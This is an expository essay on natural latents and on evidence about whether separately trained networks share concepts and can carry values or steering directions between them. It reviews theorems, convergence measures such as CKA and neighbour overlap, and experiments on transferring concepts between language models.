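The second theorem is that natural latents are the only ones with this guarantee. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants it to be a function of Bob's for every Bob who meets the assumptions. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, which trivially mediates because someone who already knows X₁ can't learn anything more by looking at it. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₂ too. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

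This argument works only if Alice's latent is a mediator. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that it could otherwise be a constant, which anyone can translate because it contains no information.

The proof of the second theorem depends on a Bob whose whole theory of the gas tank is a copy of the readings from one region. Wentworth and Lorell state that the result holds only if there are no further constraints on Bob. Real learners usually have to compress what they observe, and two networks in a laboratory may also have similar designs and training data. Under such constraints, some of Alice's concepts may carry over even if they aren't natural latents. A successful transfer between two networks therefore doesn't show that the concept is a natural latent, because the networks' similarities may explain the transfer.

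### Two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through one numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is 1 if most flips were heads and 0 if most were tails. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches. The bias is the mediator Λ, and the median of the first batch is the redundant variable Λ′.

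Mediation holds exactly, since the flips are independent for any given bias. Redundancy holds only approximately, because the first batch determines its own median but Carol can misjudge that median from the second batch if the coin is nearly fair. Summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts gives an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits.

A rough calculation supports this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so the median is seriously uncertain only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. Such biases make up 6 per cent of the range, and the uncertainty in these cases is about one bit, which gives an average of 0.06 bits.

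The theorem's error bound adds the mediation error to twice the redundancy error:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The factor of two allows for an error in each batch. Here the first batch has no error, so a more careful count lowers the bound to 0.058. Before any flips, the median is equally likely to take either value, so its uncertainty is one bit. Knowing the bias therefore removes at least 88 per cent of that uncertainty, or about 94 per cent by the tighter bound.

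This translation works only from biases to medians, because a median of 1 leaves open whether the coin lands heads 52 or 95 per cent of the time. An agent with a goal about medians could keep it after switching to a model with biases, but a goal about biases would not survive a switch to medians. A self-improving agent would usually move in the favourable direction, from a coarser model to a finer one.

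### No networks in the premises

The theorem's premises don't involve neurons, layers, training or goals. Wentworth and Lorell call Alice and Bob agents, but neither takes any actions. The theorem would apply equally to two weather models, or to a language model and a scientist, provided each had a probability distribution and a latent that mediates.

This independence is stronger than in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem about deep linear networks, which depends on the training method. An agent could rebuild itself in any way, and the result would still hold if its new model met the premises. That offers some support for the claim that laboratory networks and a self-improving agent share a mechanism.

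The theorem does not guarantee that learners will represent natural latents in a usable form, but Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a system that has to make its predictions through a narrow channel will often have it as an intermediate step. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to work despite losing any single input will often keep track of it. Both reasons apply to image classifiers as well as to agents.

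Applying the theory to a particular network takes more work, because a network's activity doesn't come divided into latents. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, a researcher would have to show that activity along some directions in the network mediates between two sets of die rolls, and that either set is enough to estimate that activity. If both hold, the activity approximately matches what Alice calls the bias of the die. In the discussion of the forum version of *Natural Latents*, one of the authors warned that anyone who applies the work directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about abstraction, language and agency. The authors want a general theory of agency first. This is more a judgement about research strategy than an argument against experiments, but it means the theory's developers don't think it is ready to interpret experimental results.

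### When the new model predicts better

Agents usually replace a world model because the new one predicts better, so agreement on observables is an awkward assumption for ontology shifts. Even de Blanc's corridor violates it. The four-cell model predicts that an agent starting at the left end will receive the right-end signal after three steps, while the five-cell model predicts four.

The assumption is less demanding than it looks, because the models only have to agree about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell mention general relativity, which has to give the same results as Newton's theory where Newton's was already accurate. A Newtonian who worked with natural latents over those phenomena could be sure, without knowing the later theory, that the concepts would still be available in it. Similarly, the discovery of atomic nuclei changes few predictions about how a diamond bends light or scratches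 glass.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near-agreement does not, in general, guarantee that a concept survives. Suppose that a million random bits go into a cable. If the cable works, the same bits come out, and if it is broken, a million unrelated bits come out. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and gives only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it is broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and gives only a 2⁻⁵⁰ chance that it works.

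Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used to compare models. For Alice, the million-bit message is a natural latent, with an error of about a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two ends of the cable have almost nothing in common, so the natural latent is empty, with an equally small error. Their natural latents differ by a million bits, and a long enough message would make the difference arbitrarily large. So no general theorem can use the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two models' predictions to bound the difference between their natural latents.

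One commenter wondered whether this was a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so a small amount of evidence ought to be able to change an ontology. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it counts against any guarantee that a concept will survive. Fifty bits of evidence would change Alice's model into Bob's, and a goal about "the message that both ends share" would then apply to nearly nothing. Another commenter suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own ontology, and weigh them. The agent would then still have a model in which the old goal made sense, even if it no longer believed that model.

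There are two partial repairs. A later addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a way to construct natural latents that stay close when the predictions are close, but its error bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* replaces probabilities with the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the data. According to the paper, this version avoids the problem with near-agreement. However, no general procedure can find the shortest program.

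A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* pointed out that a fully robust theorem would guarantee an approximate map from a superintelligence's concepts to people's wherever the superintelligence was not much better than people at predicting some part of the world. One of the authors agreed, provided such a theorem existed. Even then, the theorem would not guarantee a map for areas where the superintelligence predicted far better than people.

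### Many concepts are not natural latents

A natural latent need not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are otherwise independent. A little noise usually rules this out, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) observes that one per cent is enough. The paper calls exact natural latents "measure-zero objects", meaning a randomly chosen distribution would practically never have one.

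A coin toss shows why. Let X₁ be the result of a fair toss and X₂ a report of it that is wrong one time in a hundred. Apart from constants, no function of the result always equals a function of the report. A constant is redundant, but it doesn't explain why the report is nearly always right, so only an approximation is possible. X₁ mediates exactly, and the report leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. That may be tolerable for one toss, but over a million tosses the same choice leaves about 80,000 bits. Temperature does much better because a measurement averages over a huge number of molecules. The theory is best suited to concepts for which there is a lot of evidence in many places.

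How the observations are divided also matters. If 1,000 rolls of a die count as 1,000 separate observations, no single roll reveals the die's bias. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another, since each half gives almost the same estimate of the bias. The theorem takes the division as given, so Alice and Bob must agree on one before it applies. One could argue for grouping neighbouring things together because physical influences are local, but that argument is not part of the theorem.

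The theory of redundancy itself also has a gap. *Natural Latents* requires each part of the observations to almost determine the latent. Earlier work used a looser kind of latent, which could include its own randomness, and gave weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that a latent of the stricter kind exists wherever one of the looser kind does. An update to the forum version of *Natural Latents* reports a fatal flaw in the proof, so the question is still open.

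For value transfer, though, the concept in the goal doesn't have to be a full natural latent. The first theorem requires only that Alice's concept be redundant and that Bob's latent mediate. For example, the politeness of a letter may be clear from either half, even though it doesn't explain everything the halves have in common, such as their subject and author. Politeness would then carry over to any model whose latent did explain everything they have in common.

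The harder cases are things that people care about but can't reliably infer from observations, such as the diamond in the vault, as another commenter on *Natural Latents* noted. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy, the cameras show the same pictures, so the diamond's presence is not redundant across the cameras. A better model might well represent the diamond, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it. The same applies to any concept that depends partly on the thinker's own internals, since these may not show up in the shared observations.

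Translating a concept into the new world model does not settle every question about the goal. In Armstrong's carbon-13 example, an agent could recover the old concept of carbon perfectly and still not know whether the goal should count both isotopes.

### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against the hypothesis about learners, claiming that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue. Someone who has never come across a laptop won't have a concept of one. A program with unlimited memory can list what to do in every situation, so it doesn't need general categories.

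In the essay's most important example, two systems with different goals play a game on a board of 36 pixels, each black or white. Both see the whole board, can flip pixels, and have to use short programs. The first earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half, so it will presumably form the categories "top half" and "bottom half". The second earns points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner square, so it will presumably form the categories "rim" and "inner square". If learners must have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals before they converge, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

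In the discussion below the essay, Wentworth replied that only the shared environment is essential. Systems with different senses can still converge, but they need to be more capable. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they developed useful concepts of both. Wentworth accepts that the hypothesis would be falsified if systems with fairly general capabilities but different goals and constraints failed to converge. Narrower systems should use different subsets of one discrete set of natural abstractions, rather than concepts that vary along a continuum. Other concepts are possible, but Wentworth expects them to take far more resources to use.

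In the conversation about gas pressure described earlier, Wentworth, the second speaker, also considered an observer who cares only about the future position of one particle. Because of chaos, any realistic measurement of the gas now predicts that position no better than pressure, volume and temperature do, so the observer's goal doesn't require a different summary. Wentworth accepted that the summary depends on what the observer's senses can distinguish. The reply was that capable agents overcome the limits of their senses, for instance by building thermal cameras, and that an agent that doesn't yet know what it will need has reason to learn many abstractions.

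The pixel game is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. The starting colours are random and independent, so no part of the board carries information about another, and the only natural latent is the empty one. All the categories therefore had to come from the goals. A commenter added that if both systems played on the same board, each would need the other's categories to predict what would happen to the pixels. By the same logic, an AI system that has to predict people has a reason to learn the concepts they use. But the game does show that a goal can rest on categories that are not natural latents of the environment, and nothing guarantees that those categories will survive a change of world model.

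Wentworth's defence also makes narrow networks a poorer test of the hypothesis. If two image classifiers don't share a concept, a defender can say that neither was general enough to need it. A critic can attribute any concept they do share to their similar data and constraints. Networks with broad training and different kinds of input would be a better test, whether or not they are agents.

### Translations that an experimenter can fit

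The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Bob's latent might contain the temperature in encrypted form. The theorem would still hold, because the latent would determine the temperature, but nobody without the key could use it. Even if the translation were easy, the theorem doesn't imply that an agent would look for it or apply it to its goals. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge the first difficulty, noting that agents that want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

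*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from a definition that is easier to use, in which a person's ontology λ gives each possible course of events ξ a list of feature strengths. A list of weights R records how much the person likes or dislikes each feature, and the value of ξ is the weighted sum, G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩. In the paper's example, one child likes stories with non-linear storytelling (weight 2) and scariness (1), and dislikes moral lessons (−1) and rule-breaking (−2).

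Suppose another system has an ontology λ̂ with different features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the second list of feature strengths into the first, so that Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ. The preferences then carry over by simple algebra:

G(ξ) = ⟨Ψλ̂(ξ), R⟩ = ⟨λ̂(ξ), ΨᵀR⟩

The weights for the new features are ΨᵀR. For example, a language model might have no feature for scariness, but scariness might equal its "monsters" feature plus half its "darkness" feature. The child's liking for scary stories would then become a weight of 1 on monsters and 0.5 on darkness.

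Lang and Forré are mainly concerned with feedback from people who misunderstand what an AI system has done. A reviewer may approve code because they overlooked a security flaw. A matrix that correctly recovers the flaw would then give a misleading explanation of the approval. They therefore define a belief-compatible translation, which must reproduce both the features and the person's beliefs about them. They compare such translations to sparse autoencoders, which map a language model's internal activity linearly to features that people can interpret. They tentatively propose using large models to represent human ontologies in this way.

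Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a translation must exist, but the translation could take any form. Lang and Forré specify a convenient form but don't show that two given systems will have a translation of that form. In the politeness experiment, a linear map between the two networks would be a matrix of this kind, and researchers can measure how well one fits.

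## Do differently built networks learn the same concepts?

A concept can be translated between two networks only if both represent it. Much of the evidence that separately trained networks share concepts comes from research on representational convergence, the growing similarity between their internal representations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the boldest claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), proposing that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality, regardless of architecture, training objective or type of data.

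This goes further than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it concerns the whole arrangement of a network's activity, not just its high-level concepts. It also predicts a trend with capability, which would make success between small networks a lower bound for larger ones.

### Neighbours and overall geometry

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision networks and the images' captions to language models, then compared how the two kinds of network arranged them. Their main measure was mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each image-caption pair i, one finds the k images that the vision network places closest to image i and the k captions that the language model places closest to caption i. The score for i is the share of these neighbours that match:

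|N_image(i) ∩ N_text(i)| / k

The overlap is the average over all the pairs. Huh and colleagues set k to 10. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement on the language model OpenLLaMA and the vision network DINOv2 and got an overlap of 0.135. This means the two networks shared an average of 1.35 of their ten neighbours, whereas they would share about 0.1 neighbours by chance.

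Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement as a whole. Let X be a table of one network's activity, with a row for each input and a column for each value in the layer, and let Y be the same table for the other network. After shifting every column to have a mean of zero,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and a change of overall scale. Since it depends on every pair of inputs, including those far apart, researchers call it a global measure and neighbour overlap a local one. Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, point out, so the case for convergence rested mainly on neighbour overlap.

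### Larger networks score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being any more alike. One reason is that when a layer's width (the number of values in it) is large and there are few inputs, some values will line up by accident. For two sets of pure noise with width d and n inputs, CKA comes to about d/(n + d). Noise with a width of 8,192, the same as the largest network in their comparison, would score about 0.89 on 1,024 inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap, with k neighbours per input, is k/(n − 1), which doesn't depend on width.

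Depth also raises the score. Researchers seldom know in advance which layers correspond, so they usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer networks give 1,024 chances of a lucky match, while two four-layer networks give only 16.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They randomly reassign the captions to the images, which destroys any real correspondence, and compute the score again. Many shuffles show what chance alone would produce. They take as a threshold τ the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, and rescale the real score s:

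corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. When the reported score is a maximum over layers, each shuffle is applied to all the layers and the maximum is taken again, so that the threshold includes the increase in score from choosing the best layer.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance, another global measure, from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired networks increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them. The researchers therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks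 converge on shared local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, since identical geometry would give identical neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow.

### Did the correction remove a real trend?

In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, objected that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies. If r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of two layers, shuffling gives an average CKA of

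√(r₁ × r₂) / (n − 1)

The chance level differs from layer to layer, so the layers where it is highest tend to set the threshold for the maximum, while the highest real score may come from other layers.

Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger model's is 0.55 with a threshold of 0.35. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.31, so the correction turns a rising trend into a falling one. This can happen even if the larger model's best layers have a low chance level of their own. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

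Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between model size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over vision networks.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared layers at a fixed depth instead, the corrected trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

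That seems right, but their results are fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They predicted that correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum would avoid the problem, but the LLaMA-1 trend still reversed. Preparing the data differently also turned the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth from strongly positive to strongly negative, for both neighbour overlap and CKA. A trend that depends on how one rescales the activity is a poor basis for predicting what happens in much larger systems.

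### Which samples are related, and how far apart they are

Neighbour overlap is a local measure of relations between inputs, whereas CKA is a global measure of distances, so comparing them changes two things at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using a global measure of relations. It finds each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, even after the shuffling correction.

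They then reduced the credit for a shared link in line with how much the two networks disagreed about its length. With a penalty that cuts the credit to about two fifths for a 10 per cent mismatch, the local score kept 39 per cent of its value and the global score 35 per cent. With a penalty ten times stricter, both kept less than 6 per cent, and the trend with model size flattened. The networks therefore converge more clearly on which links exist than on how long those links are.

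The claim that relations converge globally has weaker support. Overlap between minimum spanning trees is mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, because every such tree links each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language models' trees.

Bangachev and colleagues propose a model to explain why different networks place the same objects near each other but at different distances. In the model, every object has a few attributes out of a very long list, and a network represents the object by adding up one direction for each attribute. An object has the same attributes in every network, but their weights differ, so objects that share many attributes are neighbours in every network while the exact distances vary. To support this, they extracted sparse features from several networks and found that these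 usually matched better across networks than the raw activity did. The match was also better for common words than for rare ones, as expected if networks form noisier representations of things that are rare in their training data. A goal that depends on a rare concept may therefore be harder to carry over.

For value transfer, a mismatch in distances may not matter much. A linear translation can stretch some directions and shrink others, while only rotations and uniform scaling leave a CKA score unchanged. Shi and colleagues compared pairs of separately trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Pairs trained with a penalty on large weights reliably passed tests of agreement on neighbours, distances and CKA once they had enough data, but pairs trained without the penalty never passed any of these tests, however much data they had. Yet given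 enough data, both networks in a pair captured the same linear information under every training method, so a matrix could have translated between their representations. A low CKA score therefore doesn't rule out the kind of translation that Lang and Forré describe.

### Pictures and words

Vision networks and language models take different types of input, and Koepke and colleagues argue that the two share only coarse structure. Among 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car. Among millions, the vision network's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the two neighbours don't match even though both are sensible.

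When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set of candidates to 15 million, the overlap between images and text at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks with the same type of input kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. When k grew with the set so that it always covered the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap between images and text stayed stable. Shi and colleagues agree that a larger set makes the comparison finer, and they found a similar gradient. As the set grew, overlap fell quickly between vision and language models, more slowly between different vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different random starting points.

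Poor captions don't fully explain the gap. When Koepke and colleagues had a language model describe each image in up to 500 words, agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also ranked all pairs of images by similarity in each network and correlated the rankings. By this measure, agreement between images and text was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision networks, but it was 77 to 85 per cent within a single category, such as one breed of dog. This is higher than we would expect if the networks shared nothing below the level of categories, so "only coarse" may be too strong a description of their agreement.

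The trend also looks weaker in recent models. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that, among the newer ones, higher scores on reasoning tests no longer came with greater similarity to DINOv2. The trend partly continued on tests closer to plain text prediction. If agreement has levelled off, success between small networks isn't a safe lower bound for success between larger ones.

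### Sixteen language models and 800 problems

Similar representations might still lead to different reasoning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this on 16 language models from eight families, with 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. In each model, they looked for the first layer at which a probe could predict whether the answer would be correct, and treated it as the start of the decision. The average similarity between models' representations, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models represent problems in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

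The models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few ways to do a sum correctly. Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a problem they can't solve, which makes their activity less distinctive. If so, high similarity can be a sign that the models can't solve the problem.

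These CKA scores are uncorrected, and they were computed under the conditions in which Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores. Models of these sizes typically have layers between about 1,500 and 5,000 values wide. Pure noise of that width would score between 0.66 and 0.86 on 800 problems, and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the 201 hard ones. Usama and Chang centre their data by subtracting the mean from each column, but this does not prevent the inflation.

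Real activity varies in far fewer directions than noise does, so the actual inflation must be smaller. A score of 0.274 would hardly be possible if chance alone gave 0.66. But the effective dimension can change from layer to layer, which could explain part of the drop after the decision. Usama and Chang do not report neighbour overlap for the two stages, which would have helped settle this. In a separate comparison, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain.

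The result about hard problems is more secure. There were fewer hard problems than easy ones (201 against 224), but if the effective dimension is the same for both, this can raise the chance level for the hard problems by at most about 0.03, less than the observed difference of 0.067. Neighbour overlap, which width doesn't inflate, was also higher for the hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584 for the easy ones.

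Surprisingly, Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. They infer that much of the similarity comes from the shared architecture, and that training makes networks less alike. Inflation could explain the CKA result, since random noise with very many dimensions would score about 0.864. But it can't explain the higher neighbour overlap in the untrained networks (0.592 against 0.435), because chance would give less than 0.01.

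Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, got a different result for one pair of models. CKA was again far higher without training, at about 0.81 compared with 0.014, but neighbour overlap was higher with training, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06. A few very large activations dominated the trained models, which would give them an effective dimension close to one. By the formula from Shi and colleagues, chance CKA for the 48 words in the test would then be about 0.02 for the trained models and close to 1 for an untrained network, which spreads its activity over hundreds of values. The difference in CKA may therefore have nothing to do with shared concepts.

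The conflict over neighbour overlap may come from the inputs. Usama and Chang used whole problems from four benchmarks, each with its own format and vocabulary. Even a random network will tend to place texts with the same words near each other. Cárdenas Piepereit used single words, chosen in pairs that were related in meaning but spelled differently, so an untrained network had little shared spelling to match them by. If this is right, the random networks scored high because they grouped texts by wording, and their scores don't show that the agreement between trained networks comes only from their architecture. An experimenter could check this with problems that share a topic but few words.

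### From similar activity to similar effects

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use what they share. A probe that predicted whether one model's answers were correct was right 66 per cent of the time on other models, only slightly better than the 63 per cent from always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probe relied on changed 1.5 per cent of answers, or 5.5 per cent in a larger test. So a direction that lets an experimenter read a concept may have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

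Cárdenas Piepereit tested effects more directly, by moving activity from one language model into another after a small network had learned to translate it. For three pairs of models with the same basic design, the translated activity matched the right question out of 20 candidates 45 to 50 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent by chance. For a pair that included FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads text in both directions, the match rate was no better than chance.

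The next step was to insert the translated activity into the receiving model while it was generating text. This steered the text towards the original question in only one of the three pairs, in 7 of 30 trials compared with none for a control. Even then, the text was usually related to the question without answering it. For example, when the activity came from a question about the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle. In the two failed pairs, the receiving model was Mistral-7B, which had done as well as the others at the matching stage. The study was small, and the failures might come from the choice of layer or from the use of compressed models, so it is weak evidence that architecture prevents transfer. It does show that a good match between representations does not guarantee that a transferred concept will work.

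### Orbits and molecules

All these comparisons test whether networks' activity matches. Researchers can also start from a concept that people are confident is right and test whether a network has learned it. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this for planetary motion. They trained a network to predict orbits, which it did very accurately. Then they gave it a little new information and examined how it extrapolated, expecting this to reveal its underlying model. The network showed no tendency towards Newtonian mechanics, and the formula that best fitted its predictions of force was nonsense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that gravitational forces failed to emerge even in a network the size of GPT-2, trained on 20 billion tokens.

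The network clearly predicts well without the concept a physicist would use. This is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis than it looks, because a network that sees only orbits may not need more than their shape and timing. Kepler showed that these are enough to predict where a planet will be, before anyone had a theory of gravity. Still, the case shows that an agent could have an excellent predictive model with no convenient counterpart to a goal about forces.

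Models of chemistry give a more favourable result. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some read molecules as strings of text, and others take the positions of atoms in three dimensions. The two groups agreed more closely than any vision and language models had in earlier work, partly because for small molecules the string determines most of the structure. Models that predicted energy better were also more similar to the best one. The paper used only each model's last hidden layer, so searching over layers can't have inflated the similarity scores.

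They also found that training data influenced a model's representations more than its architecture did. Two models with nearly the same design, one trained on small molecules and the other on materials, had very different representations. On structures very unlike their training data, almost all the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Similarity scores can therefore be high because models capture the input in the same way or because none of them captures it, as Usama and Chang found with hard problems. This matters for ontology shifts because unfamiliar phenomena are often what forces an agent to change its model.

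### The world or the data

The influence of training data supports a common objection to the convergence hypotheses, that networks may agree because they have all learned how people see and describe the world. People took the photographs in the usual datasets, mostly of objects that interest them, and wrote the captions. A learner with different data might form different concepts. Usama and Chang likewise cite evidence that overlap between datasets and tasks helps cause convergence.

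Defenders reply that training on narrow data is a poor test. If a capable system learned from photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures together, the peculiarities of each source should matter less, and what remained should reflect the world. Critics answer that people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them, so more data would broaden the human perspective but still be limited by it. They add that physics uses different theories at different scales, so even unlimited data might not lead to a single ontology.

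The chemistry results partly support the defenders. Much of the data comes from physical simulations, and human descriptions of how molecules look couldn't explain why a text-based model and a three-dimensional one agree. People still chose the molecules and the approximations, but those choices don't determine how atoms attract one another, so some of the agreement must come from the structure of matter. Nobody knows how much of the agreement between vision and language models has a similar source, because there is no comparable dataset of everyday scenes that people didn't select.

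The objection matters less for goals that use human concepts, such as keeping people healthy, because an agent and its successors would only need to keep learning from human data. Trouble is more likely when a successor gathers most of its data itself, with instruments it designed. No existing comparison of networks includes such a case.

Landau and Keren (2026) draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor in *The Concept of Representation in ML* to argue that even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't show what they represent. If a state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light, it could represent dogs, with occasional mistakes, or it could represent "dog, or horse in poor light". Correlations alone can't show which. Similarly, two networks might have matching representations that respond to both diamonds and perfect copies. Even if a value carried over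 exactly from one network to the other, it would still be unclear which of these objects the system was supposed to protect. Landau and Keren think that what a representation stands for depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. If so, a classifier gives less evidence about this than an agent, because it does little with its concepts.

### How much architecture matters

Most of this research compares networks that are built fairly similarly. Nearly all the vision and language models are transformers, the design behind almost every current language model, and they differ mainly in size, training objective and data. The chemistry models vary more in design, and their agreement is the best evidence that architecture matters less than data. The failure with FLAN-T5 is evidence against this, but it is a single case, and that model also had a different training objective.

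Within this range, architecture does not seem to be the main obstacle to sharing concepts. In the study by Koepke and colleagues, language models from different families ordered images from verbal descriptions in nearly the same way, even when the images were similar, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Vision and language models share broad categories but differ in much of the finer detail. Moving a value between two language models is therefore an easy test, while moving one from a language model to a vision network is likely to lose detail even if the method is sound.

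## How well do concepts and preferences carry from one network to another?

Similar activity makes a transfer plausible, but the only way to find out is to try one. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved concepts among three language models from different companies: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each pair of models, they took 12,800 pieces of text from Wikipedia and recorded the activity of one middle layer at the end of each piece. They then fitted an affine map, which multiplies one model's activity by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

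h_B ≈ M_AB h_A + b_AB

They fitted a second map, M_BA, separately in the other direction, because a matrix between layers of different widths has no inverse.

The Wikipedia text had no concept labels, which matters because a map fitted on labelled true and false statements could simply learn the difference between them. With neutral text, a carried concept can work only if both models already represent it along directions that the map connects. The two main concepts were truthfulness, based on true and false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, and sentiment, based on restaurant and shop reviews.

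### One vector becomes two

A probe and a steering direction may be the same list of numbers in network A, but they need different translations into network B. Steering adds a vector δ to A's activity. The forward map sends h_A + δ to M_AB h_A + M_AB δ + b_AB. The constant b_AB is the same with or without steering, so B's activity should move by M_AB δ.

A probe multiplies activity by a list of weights w to get a score. In B, the experimenter has only B's activity, and has to translate it back into A's terms before applying w:

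w · (M_BA h_B) = (M_BAᵀ w) · h_B

The weights in B are therefore M_BAᵀ w, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the old weights. This is the linear form of de Blanc's U ∘ φ, and Lang and Forré use the same rule for preference weights. A constant term in the map shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change their order.

Suppose network A has two features, friendly wording and formality, and politeness is their sum, so w = (1, 1). Network B has the same features but stores friendliness at double the scale and formality at half, so a text with activity (3, 1) in A has activity (6, 0.5) in B. The table shows what happens to the vector (1, 1) under each rule.

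| | Forward map | Transpose of the reverse map |
|---|---|---|
| Vector in B | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) |
| Politeness score of the text (4 in A) | 12.25 | 4 |
| Effect of adding the vector, in A's units (should be 1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0.25, 4) |

The forward-mapped vector gives friendliness far too much weight when used as a probe, and the other vector pushes almost entirely on formality when used for steering. The two mapping rules give the same vector only if the map preserves lengths and angles, as a rotation does.

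### A feature that only B has

B might also have a third value, for sarcasm, which A does not represent. If nothing in the Wikipedia text is sarcastic, this value is always zero in the data used to fit the map. The carried probe then has weights (0.5, 2, k), and every k fits that data perfectly because k is always multiplied by zero. A sarcastic text with activity (6, 0.5, 1) scores 4 + k, so the probe rates it as polite as a sincere text with the same first two values if k = 0, but gives it −1 if k = −5.

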